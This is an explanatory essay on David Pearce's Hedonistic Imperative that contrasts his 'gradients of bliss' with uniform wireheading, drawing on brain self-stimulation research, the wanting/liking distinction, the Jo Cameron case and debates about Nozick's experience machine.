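# David Pearce's Hedonistic Imperative: gradients of bliss versus uniform wireheading

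## The 1995 manifesto and the place it gave to wireheading

*The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), an online manifesto by the British philosopher David Pearce, argues that biotechnology can and should abolish suffering in every creature that feels and replace it with lifelong happiness. The first half of the proposal is abolitionism, here the view that technology should end all involuntary suffering in sentient life. Pearce calls the second half paradise engineering, which means redesigning minds so that they are happy by nature. He proposes gradients of bliss, a life in which pleasure still rises and falls with events but never gives way to anything unpleasant. This is easily confused with wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, or changing it in any way that produces reward regardless of what happens. A wirehead would experience uniform bliss, in which pleasure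 stays at one constant level, usually imagined as the highest possible.

Pearce has worked outside the universities. He was born in 1959 and studied at Brasenose College, Oxford, according to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In an interview with Sosis (2023) in *What It's Like to be a Philosopher*, he discusses his scholarship to Oxford and his dropping out. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, which promotes the use of technology to change human nature. In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) credits Lewis Mancini with the earliest scientifically literate blueprint, a 1990 article in *Medical Hypotheses* that combined brain stimulation with genetic engineering. Pearce came across the article more than a decade after writing his own blueprint.

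### Hedonic tone and the set-point

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the point at which it feels neither. Most people move above and below hedonic zero during a day. Most also have a hedonic set-point, a level to which their mood tends to return after good or bad events. Pearce calls the feedback processes that pull it back the hedonic treadmill, a phrase he takes from the psychologist Michael Eysenck, and compares them to a thermostat.

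A change to this system can alter the level around which mood varies, how much it varies, or both. Wireheading raises the level and removes the variation. Pearce wants to raise the level enough that even the lowest moods stay above hedonic zero, which would abolish suffering and still leave some days better than others.

### The self-stimulating rat

The usual picture of wireheading comes from experiments at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. James Olds, working under the psychologist D. O. Hebb, had planned to study a part of the midbrain involved in sleep. Pearce's website reproduces his account under the title *James Olds*. A group at Yale had just found a site where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it, and Olds more or less expected the same result. He put a rat with an implanted electrode into an enclosure about five feet square and pressed a button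 to deliver a weak current each time it approached one corner, but the rat kept returning to that corner.

Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves. Each time a rat pressed a lever in its box, it received a brief pulse through the electrode, but no food or water. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would press continually for current to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the effect was comparable to that of natural rewards, so the two inferred that the stimulation itself was rewarding.

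Olds later published counts that show the size of the effect. In a box where the pedal stood in front of the only opening, a rat that received no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, just from looking out, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rat with a rewarding electrode pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour. The best-known figures are higher still and come from a 1956 article, not the 1954 paper. Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

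So the animals gave up rest, and Pearce says they also gave up food, sleep and sex. He stresses that the rat needs no contrasting low to enjoy the high and never seems to grow bored or tolerant. He gives no references for these claims. He also locates the pleasure centres in the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway running forward from the midbrain, whereas the 1954 title names the septal area. Pressing for current shows that a rat wants it, but doesn't prove that the rat likes it.

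Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with transforming the understanding of motivation, emotion and reward. The experiment also gave people outside the laboratory an easily understood image of an animal with everything it wants and nothing else to do. Pearce's essay *Wirehead Hedonism* opens with a picture of "a rodent wirehead". In the interview Timeship Buddha, he remembers wondering as a teenager, before he wrote the manifesto, whether drugs could raise everyone's set-point "without turning us all into wirehead rats".

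### Why Pearce looks to biology

The manifesto's argument begins with natural selection. Pain drives an animal away from danger and teaches it to avoid repeating mistakes, so animals that felt pain left more copies of their genes. Pearce applies the same reasoning to sadness, anxiety and discontent, which he thinks often help our genes spread even though they are bad for us. He concludes that suffering has tended to grow worse over evolutionary time. This goes further than his argument supports, because sharper pain helps an animal only as long as it improves the animal's behavior, and Pearce grants that long-lasting depression is rarely adaptive.

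Pearce next argues that no political or economic reform can raise mood for good. Lottery winners, newly-weds and footballers who score three goals in a cup final all find that the elation fades, he writes, and most people would be periodically bored or depressed even in a recreated Garden of Eden. He offers these cases as common knowledge and cites no data for them. He gives equal weight to the exceptions. A few people live in prolonged euphoria, which psychiatrists call mania, and a few others, the "hyperthymic", have a high set-point without being manic. If some human brains already sustain a high mood, the limit on everyone else's mood is biological and can be changed.

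### The biological programme

In Chapter 1, Pearce outlines how his goal could be achieved. He admits that some of the neuroscience is "simplistic to the point of parody" and asks readers to judge the goal separately from this first sketch of the means.

Pearce's first piece of evidence is an accidental discovery from the early 1950s. Doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients iproniazid, and after a few weeks many of the patients became unusually happy. The drug blocks monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, three of the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to one another. Recreational drugs trigger the brain's feedback mechanisms, so users need larger and larger doses. Pearce argues that iproniazid avoided this effect by changing the receptors themselves over several weeks.

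Pearce's programme starts with the dopamine cells of the mesolimbic pathway, which he numbers at only 30,000 to 40,000. They die off at more than ten per cent a decade in adult life, and other neurons and the cells' own receptors inhibit them. He would multiply these cells and weaken the inhibition, aiming at first for about a hundredfold gain in the capacity for well-being. More dopamine alone would be dangerous, and he names schizophrenia and crack addiction as warnings. He therefore pairs it with serotonin, whose release accounts for most of the trust and empathy that people feel on MDMA (ecstasy). The combination should produce drive together with calm and affection.

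Until gene therapy matures, Pearce would rely on drugs, and he insists that they should act slowly. Nicotine rewards a smoker about seven seconds after inhalation, and he blames that speed, more than the mild pleasure, for the addiction. If crack took ten days to work, he suggests, it would be a much smaller social problem. A drug that lifts mood over weeks offers no immediate high to binge on.

Genetic engineering would then make the change permanent. Pearce would apply it to the body cells of living people and to the germ line, the cells that pass genes to children. It would enlarge the dopamine system, strengthen selected opioid and serotonin pathways and disable several inhibitory mechanisms, so that children inherit set-points far above today's highest. Parents who choose genes for their children's happiness would also replace the old selection pressure with a new one. Pearce would then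 extend the project to other species through cultured meat, contraception for wild herbivores and an end to predators. He predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth will occur at an exactly dateable moment, perhaps as a minor pain in an obscure marine invertebrate.

### Two justifications

*Why?*, the second chapter, makes a practical case and a moral one. The practical case rests on psychological hedonism, the theory that people act to gain pleasure and avoid pain, which Pearce treats as a rule of thumb with exceptions. He argues that people spend much of their time trying to become happy by rearranging the world around them, but the hedonic treadmill returns them to their usual level of happiness. Only changing the brain works, in his view, so refusing to do it is irrational unless there is a moral reason against it.

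Pearce concedes that the argument looks extremely weak at face value because it relies on introspection. He has never caught himself choosing an option when the thought of the alternative was clearly more satisfying. The argument has a further gap, which appears when he allows that a person may die for their country because the image of doing so satisfies them more than the image of living. A pleasant thought moves that person, but they want their country to survive, and a better-regulated dopamine system would not give them that.

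Pearce bases his moral case on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering has moral priority over increasing happiness. He holds a strong form of it, in which only actions that reduce or remove suffering have distinctively moral value, though he has nothing against making happy people happier. He accepts that it would not matter morally if nothing had ever existed, and that one would be obliged to end the world if that were the only way to end its suffering. He writes that his motive is compassion and that no amount of happiness elsewhere can justify Auschwitz. For readers who find this intolerable, he points out that ordinary utilitarians, who also count pleasure, should support the same programme, since the surest way to remove suffering is to fill life with its opposite. He also argues that value is real. In his view, experiences of value are states of the brain, as experiences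 of red are, and a judgement that reports one can be true or false.

Neither justification counts against wireheading. A population of contented wireheads contains no suffering, so a negative utilitarian has no objection to it, and an ordinary utilitarian would only have to ask whether it contains more pleasure than the alternatives. The practical case is, if anything, more favourable to wireheading. Pearce calls his own programme "the intra-cranial strategy" at one point in that chapter, and in chapter 1 he cites the self-stimulation studies as evidence that life without unpleasant experience is biologically feasible.

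### Wireheading in sections 0.3 and 0.4

This helps to explain the careful wording of the introduction. Section 0.3, "Humans Are Not Rats", opens with the possibility of a lifetime of orgasmic bliss that is not about anything, which Pearce says he will not canvass. He describes the lever-pressing rat and admits that the image is unedifying to all but the most unabashed hedonist. Then he defends people who might one day choose a subtler version of the rat's life, calling it, "in an ethical utilitarian sense, a legitimate lifestyle choice". This qualification limits his defence to the claim that utilitarian ethics gives no ground for forbidding the choice, and leaves open whether such a life is admirable. Pearce also supposes that robots would look after these people, so they would not starve.

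Pearce separates his project from the wireheaded rat only after this. He says wireheading is one item on "a very large menu", but because it is the easiest to picture, readers may wrongly take it to stand for the whole project and dismiss the abolition of suffering along with it. In this passage he objects to wireheading as a misleading symbol and does not argue that constant ecstasy would be bad for the person who has it.

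In section 0.4, Pearce gives an empirical reason to expect something other than wireheading. He writes that raised dopamine function strengthens motivation and tends to widen the range of activities that an animal finds worth pursuing. The future he envisages "is not, or certainly not just," an eternity on pleasure machines, which still allows the machines for those who want them. The dopamine argument is weaker than he needs, because the rat at the lever is also highly motivated but has only one thing to pursue. In section 1.6, he says that if eternal bliss were the sole aim, the rat would already point the way, but that most of us are too snobbish about our pleasures to follow it, since we want to be happy for good reasons. At this stage, that is mainly a report of what people prefer, though he also remarks briefly in section 1.1 that differences in pleasure are enough to motivate and inform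 us.

### Which words date from 1995

According to a prefatory note in the version with the copyright line 1995/2015, the whole text dates from 1995 except for some later replies to objections. Other copies contradict this. An older, undated copy of the introduction to *The Hedonistic Imperative* differs in dozens of places. Its section 0.3 is nearly the same, with the refusal to canvass the option, the large menu and the "legitimate life-style choice", although "ethical" does not yet appear before "utilitarian sense". Pearce's tolerance of wireheading therefore belongs to an early layer of the text, whether or not every word dates from 1995. Early dated evidence of the text comes from Crosby (1996), *Hedonistic Imperative*, a mailing-list post of 13 December 1996 that quoted a summary listing eugenics and clinical psychopharmacology among the means, along with nanotechnology and genetic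 engineering.

The predicted date of the last pain has also changed. An undated page, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (BLTC Research is the name on Pearce's websites), puts it probably well before the end of the third millennium. The 1995/2015 text gives the fourth millennium and treats the third as technically possible but unlikely.

Attributing the phrase "gradients of bliss" to the 1995 manifesto requires the most caution. In section 0.1 of the older introduction, the descendants Pearce imagines are "perpetually life-loving super-beings"; in the revised one, they are "animated by gradients of well-being". A short undated outline of *The Hedonistic Imperative* on Pearce's archive has "sublime happiness" where the revised abstract has "heritable gradients of bliss". However, an older BLTC Research abstract, whose only technologies are nanotechnology and genetic engineering, already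 ends its picture of the future with "gradients of bliss". The phrase is thus older than the latest revisions, but none of these copies shows that it dates from 1995, and the arguments for gradients in chapter 1 come from the revised text. Pearce has recalled dreaming of gradients as a teenager, but he did so long after he had settled on the word.

The most recent revisions are easier to date. When the website Mutable reprinted the opening chapters of *The Hedonistic Imperative* in January 2021 (Pearce, 2021), the abstract still named only genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The current BLTC Research abstract names genome editing and AI-assisted drug discovery instead. Pearce now calls his gradients "information-sensitive" and states the goal as a world in which no experience falls below hedonic zero, a term absent from the 2021 abstract.

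## The case for gradients over uniform bliss, 1999 to 2008

In the 1995 manifesto, Pearce objected to wireheading mainly as a misleading symbol of his project. His later essays give reasons to prefer gradients of bliss. In 1999 he challenged the image of the self-stimulating rat in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, and in 2008 he replied to ten objections to radical mood enrichment in BLTC's *Superhappiness*. His two main arguments are that a uniformly blissful mind could not tell better from worse and that selection would work against it. He makes them in these essays and in an undated one on utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

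### The argument from information

Pearce starts his argument with the function of feelings. In the 1999 essay, he writes that raw highs and lows would be useless to an animal's genes if they were not about anything. A feeling helps only when it attaches to something the animal perceives or imagines, such as food or a rival, and affects what it does next.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce concludes that self-stimulation of the brain is incompatible with intelligence or critical insight because it is uniformly rewarding. A chess player who felt the same delight at a winning move and at a blunder would learn nothing from the delight. Pearce mentions a real case in *Superhappiness*. Electrical stimulation of one part of the left temporal cortex makes everything seem hilarious, so the person can no longer tell good jokes from bad ones by how amusing they feel.

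The fourth objection in that essay is that people need something like anxiety and discontent to notice their mistakes and make progress. Pearce replies that negative feedback can survive even if the lowest future mood is higher than today's highest. A dip in pleasure would then alert people to mistakes, as displeasure does now. Future boredom, for instance, would only have to feel less interesting than spellbound fascination. He thinks the range of feeling could even widen, although fine gradations would be enough for most purposes.

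The argument rules out uniform bliss only if hedonic tone is the signal that guides the mind. A thermostat responds to cold without feeling it, and a blissful mind might track its mistakes in a similar way. Pearce must therefore also claim that creatures like us cannot evaluate things without feeling them as better or worse.

### A worked example

Suppose someone can stay at home for the evening or visit a relative, who is equally likely to start a quarrel or serve a good dinner. On a scale where 0 is hedonic zero, a quarrel feels like −6, an evening at home like 0, and a good dinner like +5. The visit is worth (−6 + 5) / 2 = −0.5 on average, so staying at home is slightly better. The table compares this person with three altered versions.

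| Outcome | Now | 20 added | Halved, then 20 added | Uniform bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | −6 | 14 | 17 | 25 |
| Evening at home | 0 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Good dinner | +5 | 25 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Visit (average) | −0.5 | 19.5 | 19.75 | 25 |

Adding 20 to every number keeps the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them, so the person still stays at home. Even the quarrel now feels better than a good dinner does today. Halving the numbers before adding 20 produces Pearce's fine gradations and leads to the same choice, though smaller differences are easier to miss if mood also drifts for no reason. Under uniform bliss, the person has no basis for choosing between the visit and the evening at home, or even between the dinner and the quarrel.

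More generally, if v is an outcome's current value, replacing it with v′ = av + b, where a is greater than zero, preserves the ranking of outcomes and of gambles on them. The proposal depends on adding b, because multiplication alone cannot make both values positive. Multiplying by ten turns −6 into −60, and multiplying by a negative number makes the quarrel positive but the dinner negative.

Addition, however, changes the ratios between levels. A dinner at +5 is twice as pleasant as a walk at +2.5, but after adding 20 the two stand at 25 and 22.5, a ratio of about 1.1. Pearce writes in his reply to the fourth objection that hedonic "contrast-ratios" can in principle stay the same when the scale moves. This is true of ratios between the gaps, though not of ratios between the levels themselves. In each of the first three columns, the gap below the evening at home is 6/5 of the gap above it.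 Reading "contrast" as the gap between levels fits the word, and keeping the gap ratios the same is enough to preserve the choice between the visit and the evening at home.

Pearce also says that people could keep their existing preferences more or less intact. Preferences about being unconscious are an exception, because the extra 20 applies only to experiences and an unconscious person has none. Someone who would gain from an anaesthetic at −6 would lose by taking one at 14.

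### Less pleasure, or pain?

Pearce's argument requires a fall from 25 to 14 to feel like less pleasure. If it felt like pain, the person would still suffer, despite the higher numbers. An observer could not tell from behaviour alone which it felt like, because the person in the second column makes the same choices about the visit as the person in the first.

Opponent-process theory, an older account of addiction, gives some reason to expect pain. As Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a drug first produces pleasure, and the brain then sets off an unpleasant opposing process to restore its balance. With repeated use the opposing process grows stronger and lasts longer, until stopping the drug hurts. Pearce could reply that this process belongs to the hedonic treadmill, which he wants to re-engineer anyway. Robinson and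 Berridge doubt that distress is the main cause of addiction, and they cite a study in which people who stopped taking high doses of cocaine had fairly mild, short-lived symptoms.

None of this tests a fall from a permanently raised level. Small dips seem harmless in everyday life, since the end of a good meal rarely hurts, but it is less clear that a sudden loss would be. In the utilitronium essay, Pearce says the dips need not be deep, but shallower dips also give a weaker warning.

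### The argument from selection

Pearce expects evolution to favor greater happiness once parents choose their children's genes. He is responding to the eighth objection in *Superhappiness*, that evolution would eventually undo any great increase in happiness. Few depressed parents would choose a depressed child, he argues, and happy, affectionate children are more rewarding to raise. Happiness would rise even if parents had only a slight, partly heritable preference for children a little happier than themselves. Each generation would then start from a higher set-point and choose a higher one still.

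Pearce writes that wireheads will presumably always be at a reproductive disadvantage. His reason, given in the utilitronium essay, is that orgasmic bliss isn't about anything. It would give a parent no particular reason to feed a child. Happiness that guides behaviour could last indefinitely, and he imagines those who have it acting as responsible stewards of the part of the universe they can reach.

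This is a prediction about which minds will survive. It does not show that a wirehead's life is worse for the wirehead, and a utilitarian who thought such a life best might conclude that we should prevent selection from ending it. The prediction also depends on parents wanting capable children, as Pearce acknowledges. He expects that once people stop ageing, reproduction will have to be very rare and centrally controlled. Selection works only through reproduction, so it would have little effect on ageless wireheads looked after by robots, as in the scenario he defended in the manifesto. The prediction is a better argument against wireheading during the transition, while families still compete to leave descendants.

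### Wanting and liking

Both arguments treat reward as a single thing. Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggest that it has at least two parts, which he calls "wanting" and "liking". Wanting is the sometimes unconscious pull towards a reward, and liking is the pleasure of getting it.

Berridge measures liking by facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react similarly. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, so he expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken a rat's reaction to sugar. Robinson and Berridge recount that the drugs did not change it. He and his colleagues then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they still licked their lips when an experimenter put a sweet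 solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it without appearing to like it more.

Studies of people suggest the same. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate milkshakes normally even when they are apathetic about obtaining rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

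Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) lists several "hotspots", including parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where researchers can strengthen a rat's reaction to sweetness with drugs or light. Edmund Rolls disputes the distinction between liking and wanting in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He argues that one reward signal produces both the motivation to seek something and the emotion on receiving it, which would need fewer genes. His argument is hard to reconcile with the rats without dopamine, which kept the reaction but lost the motivation.

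These findings strengthen the doubt about whether the self-stimulating rat enjoys the current, even when it crosses an electrified grid to reach its lever. Neither Pearce nor critics of hedonism can therefore treat the rat as an example of perfect pleasure. Dopamine research doesn't settle what the rat feels either. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, reviewed work on the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract that rats work especially hard to stimulate. Electrodes there mainly excite fibres that carry no dopamine, and these fibres appear to drive reward-seeking by a separate route.

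Pearce knew of the distinction. The present version of the wireheading essay reports the view that dopamine produces desire and the brain's own opioids produce pleasure. Consistent with this view, it also describes how rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, whereas those with unlimited cocaine do little but take the drug, lose up to 40 per cent of their weight and die within a month. In 1995 Pearce had wanted to multiply dopamine cells, which on Berridge's account would mostly increase wanting. In 2008 he gave extra copies of an opioid receptor as his example of how to raise hedonic tone.

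The distinction is also a problem for the argument from information. If wanting can vary while liking stays the same, a mind could enjoy constant pleasure and still make sensible choices. The cocaine users did something similar on a small scale when they chose between two buttons that felt identical. Pearce could reply that liking carries information too, since rats without dopamine still learned to gape at a sweet taste after training that made it aversive. But he would have to show that intelligence needs this second source of information, and the experiments don't establish whether it does.

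### Does pleasure ever pall?

In the wireheading essay, Pearce claims that people can tire of anything except pleasure, because stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". Robinson and Berridge, however, describe addicts whose wanting grows while their liking stays level or declines, so a rat could keep pressing a lever for this stimulation even as its pleasure fades.

In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, researchers interviewed 18 people with brain implants. Seven had had spells of unusually high mood after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The spells lasted about two days, and most of the seven wished they had lasted longer. If the new voltage stayed in place, then their mood adapted to a constant current, contrary to Pearce's claim. Stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle has had longer effects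 on depression, though relief from depression is far short of bliss. Pallikaras and Shizgal cite some patients whose relief endured and others who relapsed quickly when the current stopped, but long controlled trials have yet to show a clear advantage over sham treatment.

### People who stimulated themselves

Pearce also claims in the same essay that only depressed or "deeply malaise-ridden" people stimulate themselves compulsively, and that, at least with present electrodes, human self-stimulation does not lead to uncontrolled excess. A counterexample to the second claim was already in print. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) described a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations.

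According to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point the patient stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

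Her history is consistent with the claim about malaise. According to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, she had suffered years of severe pain, depended on methadone and had a history of alcohol abuse. But she is a poor example of a happy wirehead, and her case looks more like extreme wanting with little liking. She called the sensation "pleasant discomfort", it never led to orgasm, and she had frequent anxiety attacks in the later years of compulsive use. Berridge told Chemical Mind that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description.

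Other reports have the same ambiguity. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Heath's later patient B-19, who had been hospitalised repeatedly with suicidal depression, pressed his button compulsively, but *Scientific American* reports that he never expressed real contentment while doing so. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy whose favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were approaching orgasm, but he could not reach it and was often left impatient and anxious.

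Some sites may produce more pleasure than these. *On wireheading*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites Villard and colleagues (2022), who evoked pleasant sensations mostly from the anterior insula and the amygdala. A patient's report of a pleasant sensation is better evidence of liking than a count of button presses.

The "only" in Pearce's claim remains untestable because surgeons put electrodes into the brains of people who are already ill, so almost everyone who could have become a compulsive self-stimulator had something to escape from. Nobody knows whether a healthy, contented person would also self-stimulate compulsively.

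### Jo Cameron

Pearce cites people who are happy by nature as evidence that gradients can work. In a May 2025 interview, he gave the example of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, and called for research into the less obvious pitfalls of being "innately but not uniformly happy".

Habib, Okorokov and colleagues published her case anonymously in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). She came to their attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after hand surgery that is normally very painful. They described her as talkative, happy and optimistic. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

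She had inherited two genetic changes that reduce the activity of an enzyme called FAAH. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a molecule in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One change is a common variant of the *FAAH* gene, and the other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son, who has only the deletion, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter do not have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

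Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the deletion acts. Making the same deletion in human kidney cells cut the output of the *FAAH* gene by about half. The missing stretch includes a piece of DNA that boosts *FAAH*, and without it chemical tags build up on the gene and help to shut it down. In Cameron's skin cells, the gene for BDNF, a growth factor with antidepressant effects, was about ten times as active as in cells from four other women. This might help to explain her mood, but more than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold in the same comparison, and skin cells may not show what happens in the brain. No one has turned the discovery into a treatment. Drugs that block FAAH have all failed to reach the clinic, and one caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial. Researchers later traced that reaction to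 the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

Cameron's insensitivity to pain has been harmful. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning, and her hip joint had degenerated severely without hurting. She also has long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence.

She is a single case, and questionnaires of this kind count symptoms, so a score of zero means that she reported none. It doesn't show whether she is content or blissful, or how much her mood rises and falls. "Not uniformly" is Pearce's description, and neither study measured it. Still, her active life with a husband and two children is some evidence that an unusually good mood need not stop a person from functioning.

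Her burns are closer to a cautionary example. On the worked example's scale, a burn that would feel like −6 to most people feels like roughly 0 to her, so she gets no warning from pain. Pearce's proposal requires a burn to feel like a drop from 25 to 14, steep enough to make a person pull their hand away at once.

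## The charge that engineered bliss is degenerate, and the replies since 1998

People with raised set-points might work hard, learn from their mistakes and bring up children, and still live worse lives than ours. Critics have argued that engineered bliss might cut people off from reality, make life monotonous, strip them of character and grief, or leave society docile. In 1998 Pearce devoted an essay to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a contented and obedient society. He addressed all four charges in *Superhappiness* and in the fourth chapter of the manifesto, to which he added replies over many years. Most critics picture uniform bliss, so a reply can defend gradients without defending wireheading.

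### Losing touch with reality

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He asked whether you would plug in for life. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you forget having chosen the machine, and friendly beings from another galaxy offer it to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse and concluded that there is more to life than feeling happy. He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it.

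A user of the experience machine has varied experiences and false beliefs about them, whereas a wirehead may believe nothing false but has no reason to take an interest in the outside world. Pearce mainly replies in *Superhappiness* that gradients lead to neither condition, because a higher set-point changes how people feel about the world without replacing it. He adds that the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people tend to withdraw. This correlation is only weak support for his view, since friends also make people happy and nobody has observed moods far above today's range.

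Pearce calls this reply simplistic and offers another. A mathematician wants a proof to be true as well as elegant, but a sculpture is beautiful only in someone's experience, so Pearce sees no objection to engineering that experience directly. Someone born seeing only greys would not refuse gene therapy for colour vision just because grass isn't intrinsically green. In chapter 4, Pearce finds little sense in the idea of "false" happiness, because all states of consciousness are equally real states of the brain. The feeling is real, but the person in Nozick's tank feels joy about a friend who does not exist, and the comparison with colour doesn't answer that objection. Pearce doesn't need the comparison to defend gradients of bliss, because they leave people's friends and beliefs in place.

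Surveys suggest that people refuse the experience machine partly for irrelevant reasons. Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of participants turned down the 1974 scenario, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. About a third of those who refused had ignored its terms, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers also wrote a version meant to remove such distortions, in which participants were asked what would be best for a man called Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 people chose the machine for him. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2019) notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr also found that philosophers were no better than laypeople at accepting the scenario as written. Failures of imagination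 affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) examined whether the machine itself puts people off. In their short version of Nozick's experience machine scenario, 71 per cent chose reality. They compared the machine with two less invasive offers, a pill that produces pleasant experiences and a pill that improves overall functioning. The second pill is closest to what Pearce proposes. Anyone who would take it but refuse the machine objects to leaving the world, and has no general objection to changing the mind with drugs.

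Nozick's argument would have a gap even if everyone refused to enter the machine for the right reasons. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that "matter" has two meanings. Rain may matter to someone who hopes for a dry day without being part of that person's well-being. People may likewise care about contact with reality even though it does not in itself make their lives better. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, suggests that the machine might fail to provide the pleasures of love, because a companion who doesn't love you will sooner or later bore you or misread your mood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, in which the machine simulates love perfectly.

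Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, describes a machine much closer to wireheading. It gives you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, and scientists launch you and the machine into deep space at near light-speed so that nobody can interfere. He reports that most people decline because they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love. He supports their answer with evidence that wanting and liking are separate. In one experiment, rats that were short of salt for the first time wanted an intensely salty dose, although they had never found one pleasant. Muehlhauser concludes that people desire more than pleasure, so programming a superintelligent machine to maximise pleasure would not give them what they want.

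The rats show that an animal can want something it has never enjoyed, but not that people want contact with reality for its own sake. One commenter on the post also objected that a thorough machine would stimulate wanting as well as liking, so its user might then want nothing else. Muehlhauser's argument is strongest against wireheading someone who still has other desires, which the journey into space would frustrate. It is weaker against wireheading someone from birth. It doesn't apply to gradients of bliss, which leave people free to pursue other desires, such as visiting Costa Rica.

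### Sameness and stagnation

Critics complain that constant happiness would be boring. Pearce replies that boredom is a brain mechanism, which engineers could disable. The feeling of novelty doesn't always match actual novelty. In déjà vu something new feels familiar, and in the rarer jamais vu something familiar feels new. He concludes that every second of life could have the thrill of a revelation. But disabling boredom would remove only the feeling, and a life can be repetitive without seeming so. A constant thrill also conflicts with his own argument that happiness must vary to carry information.

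Bramble argues that repetition should trouble even a hedonist. He borrows the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying himself sexually. Porky has no friends or interesting knowledge, but he is never bored or in pain. He does not seem well off, however long he lives. Bramble argues that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from earlier ones, adds nothing in itself to how well a whole life goes. Love, learning and art keep producing new pleasures, because each friend is unique and a Chopin nocturne is enjoyable in a different way from a Beatles song. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive. A repeated pleasure, such as a daily coffee, may still help someone reach new ones by relaxing or sustaining them.

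If Bramble is right, a wirehead gains something from the first stretch of bliss and nothing from the next thousand years. But he must then either explain why repeated pains are different or accept that the hundredth identical migraine does no harm in itself. His principle also gives no special support to gradients. Someone whose pleasure moved between 14 and 25 every day for a thousand years would be repeating themselves too, unless they also found new kinds of pleasure. Pearce expects them to, since he thinks there are potentially as many ways of being happy as of being wretched.

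In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2016) bases a defence of wireheading on this kind of variety. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which comes from stimulants or exercise, slow euphoria, which comes from opioids or a hug, and spiritual euphoria, which people seek through philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs. He thinks wireheading with only one of these goes wrong. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Slow euphoria makes people less productive, and spiritual euphoria can change their beliefs in ways that make ordinary life difficult.

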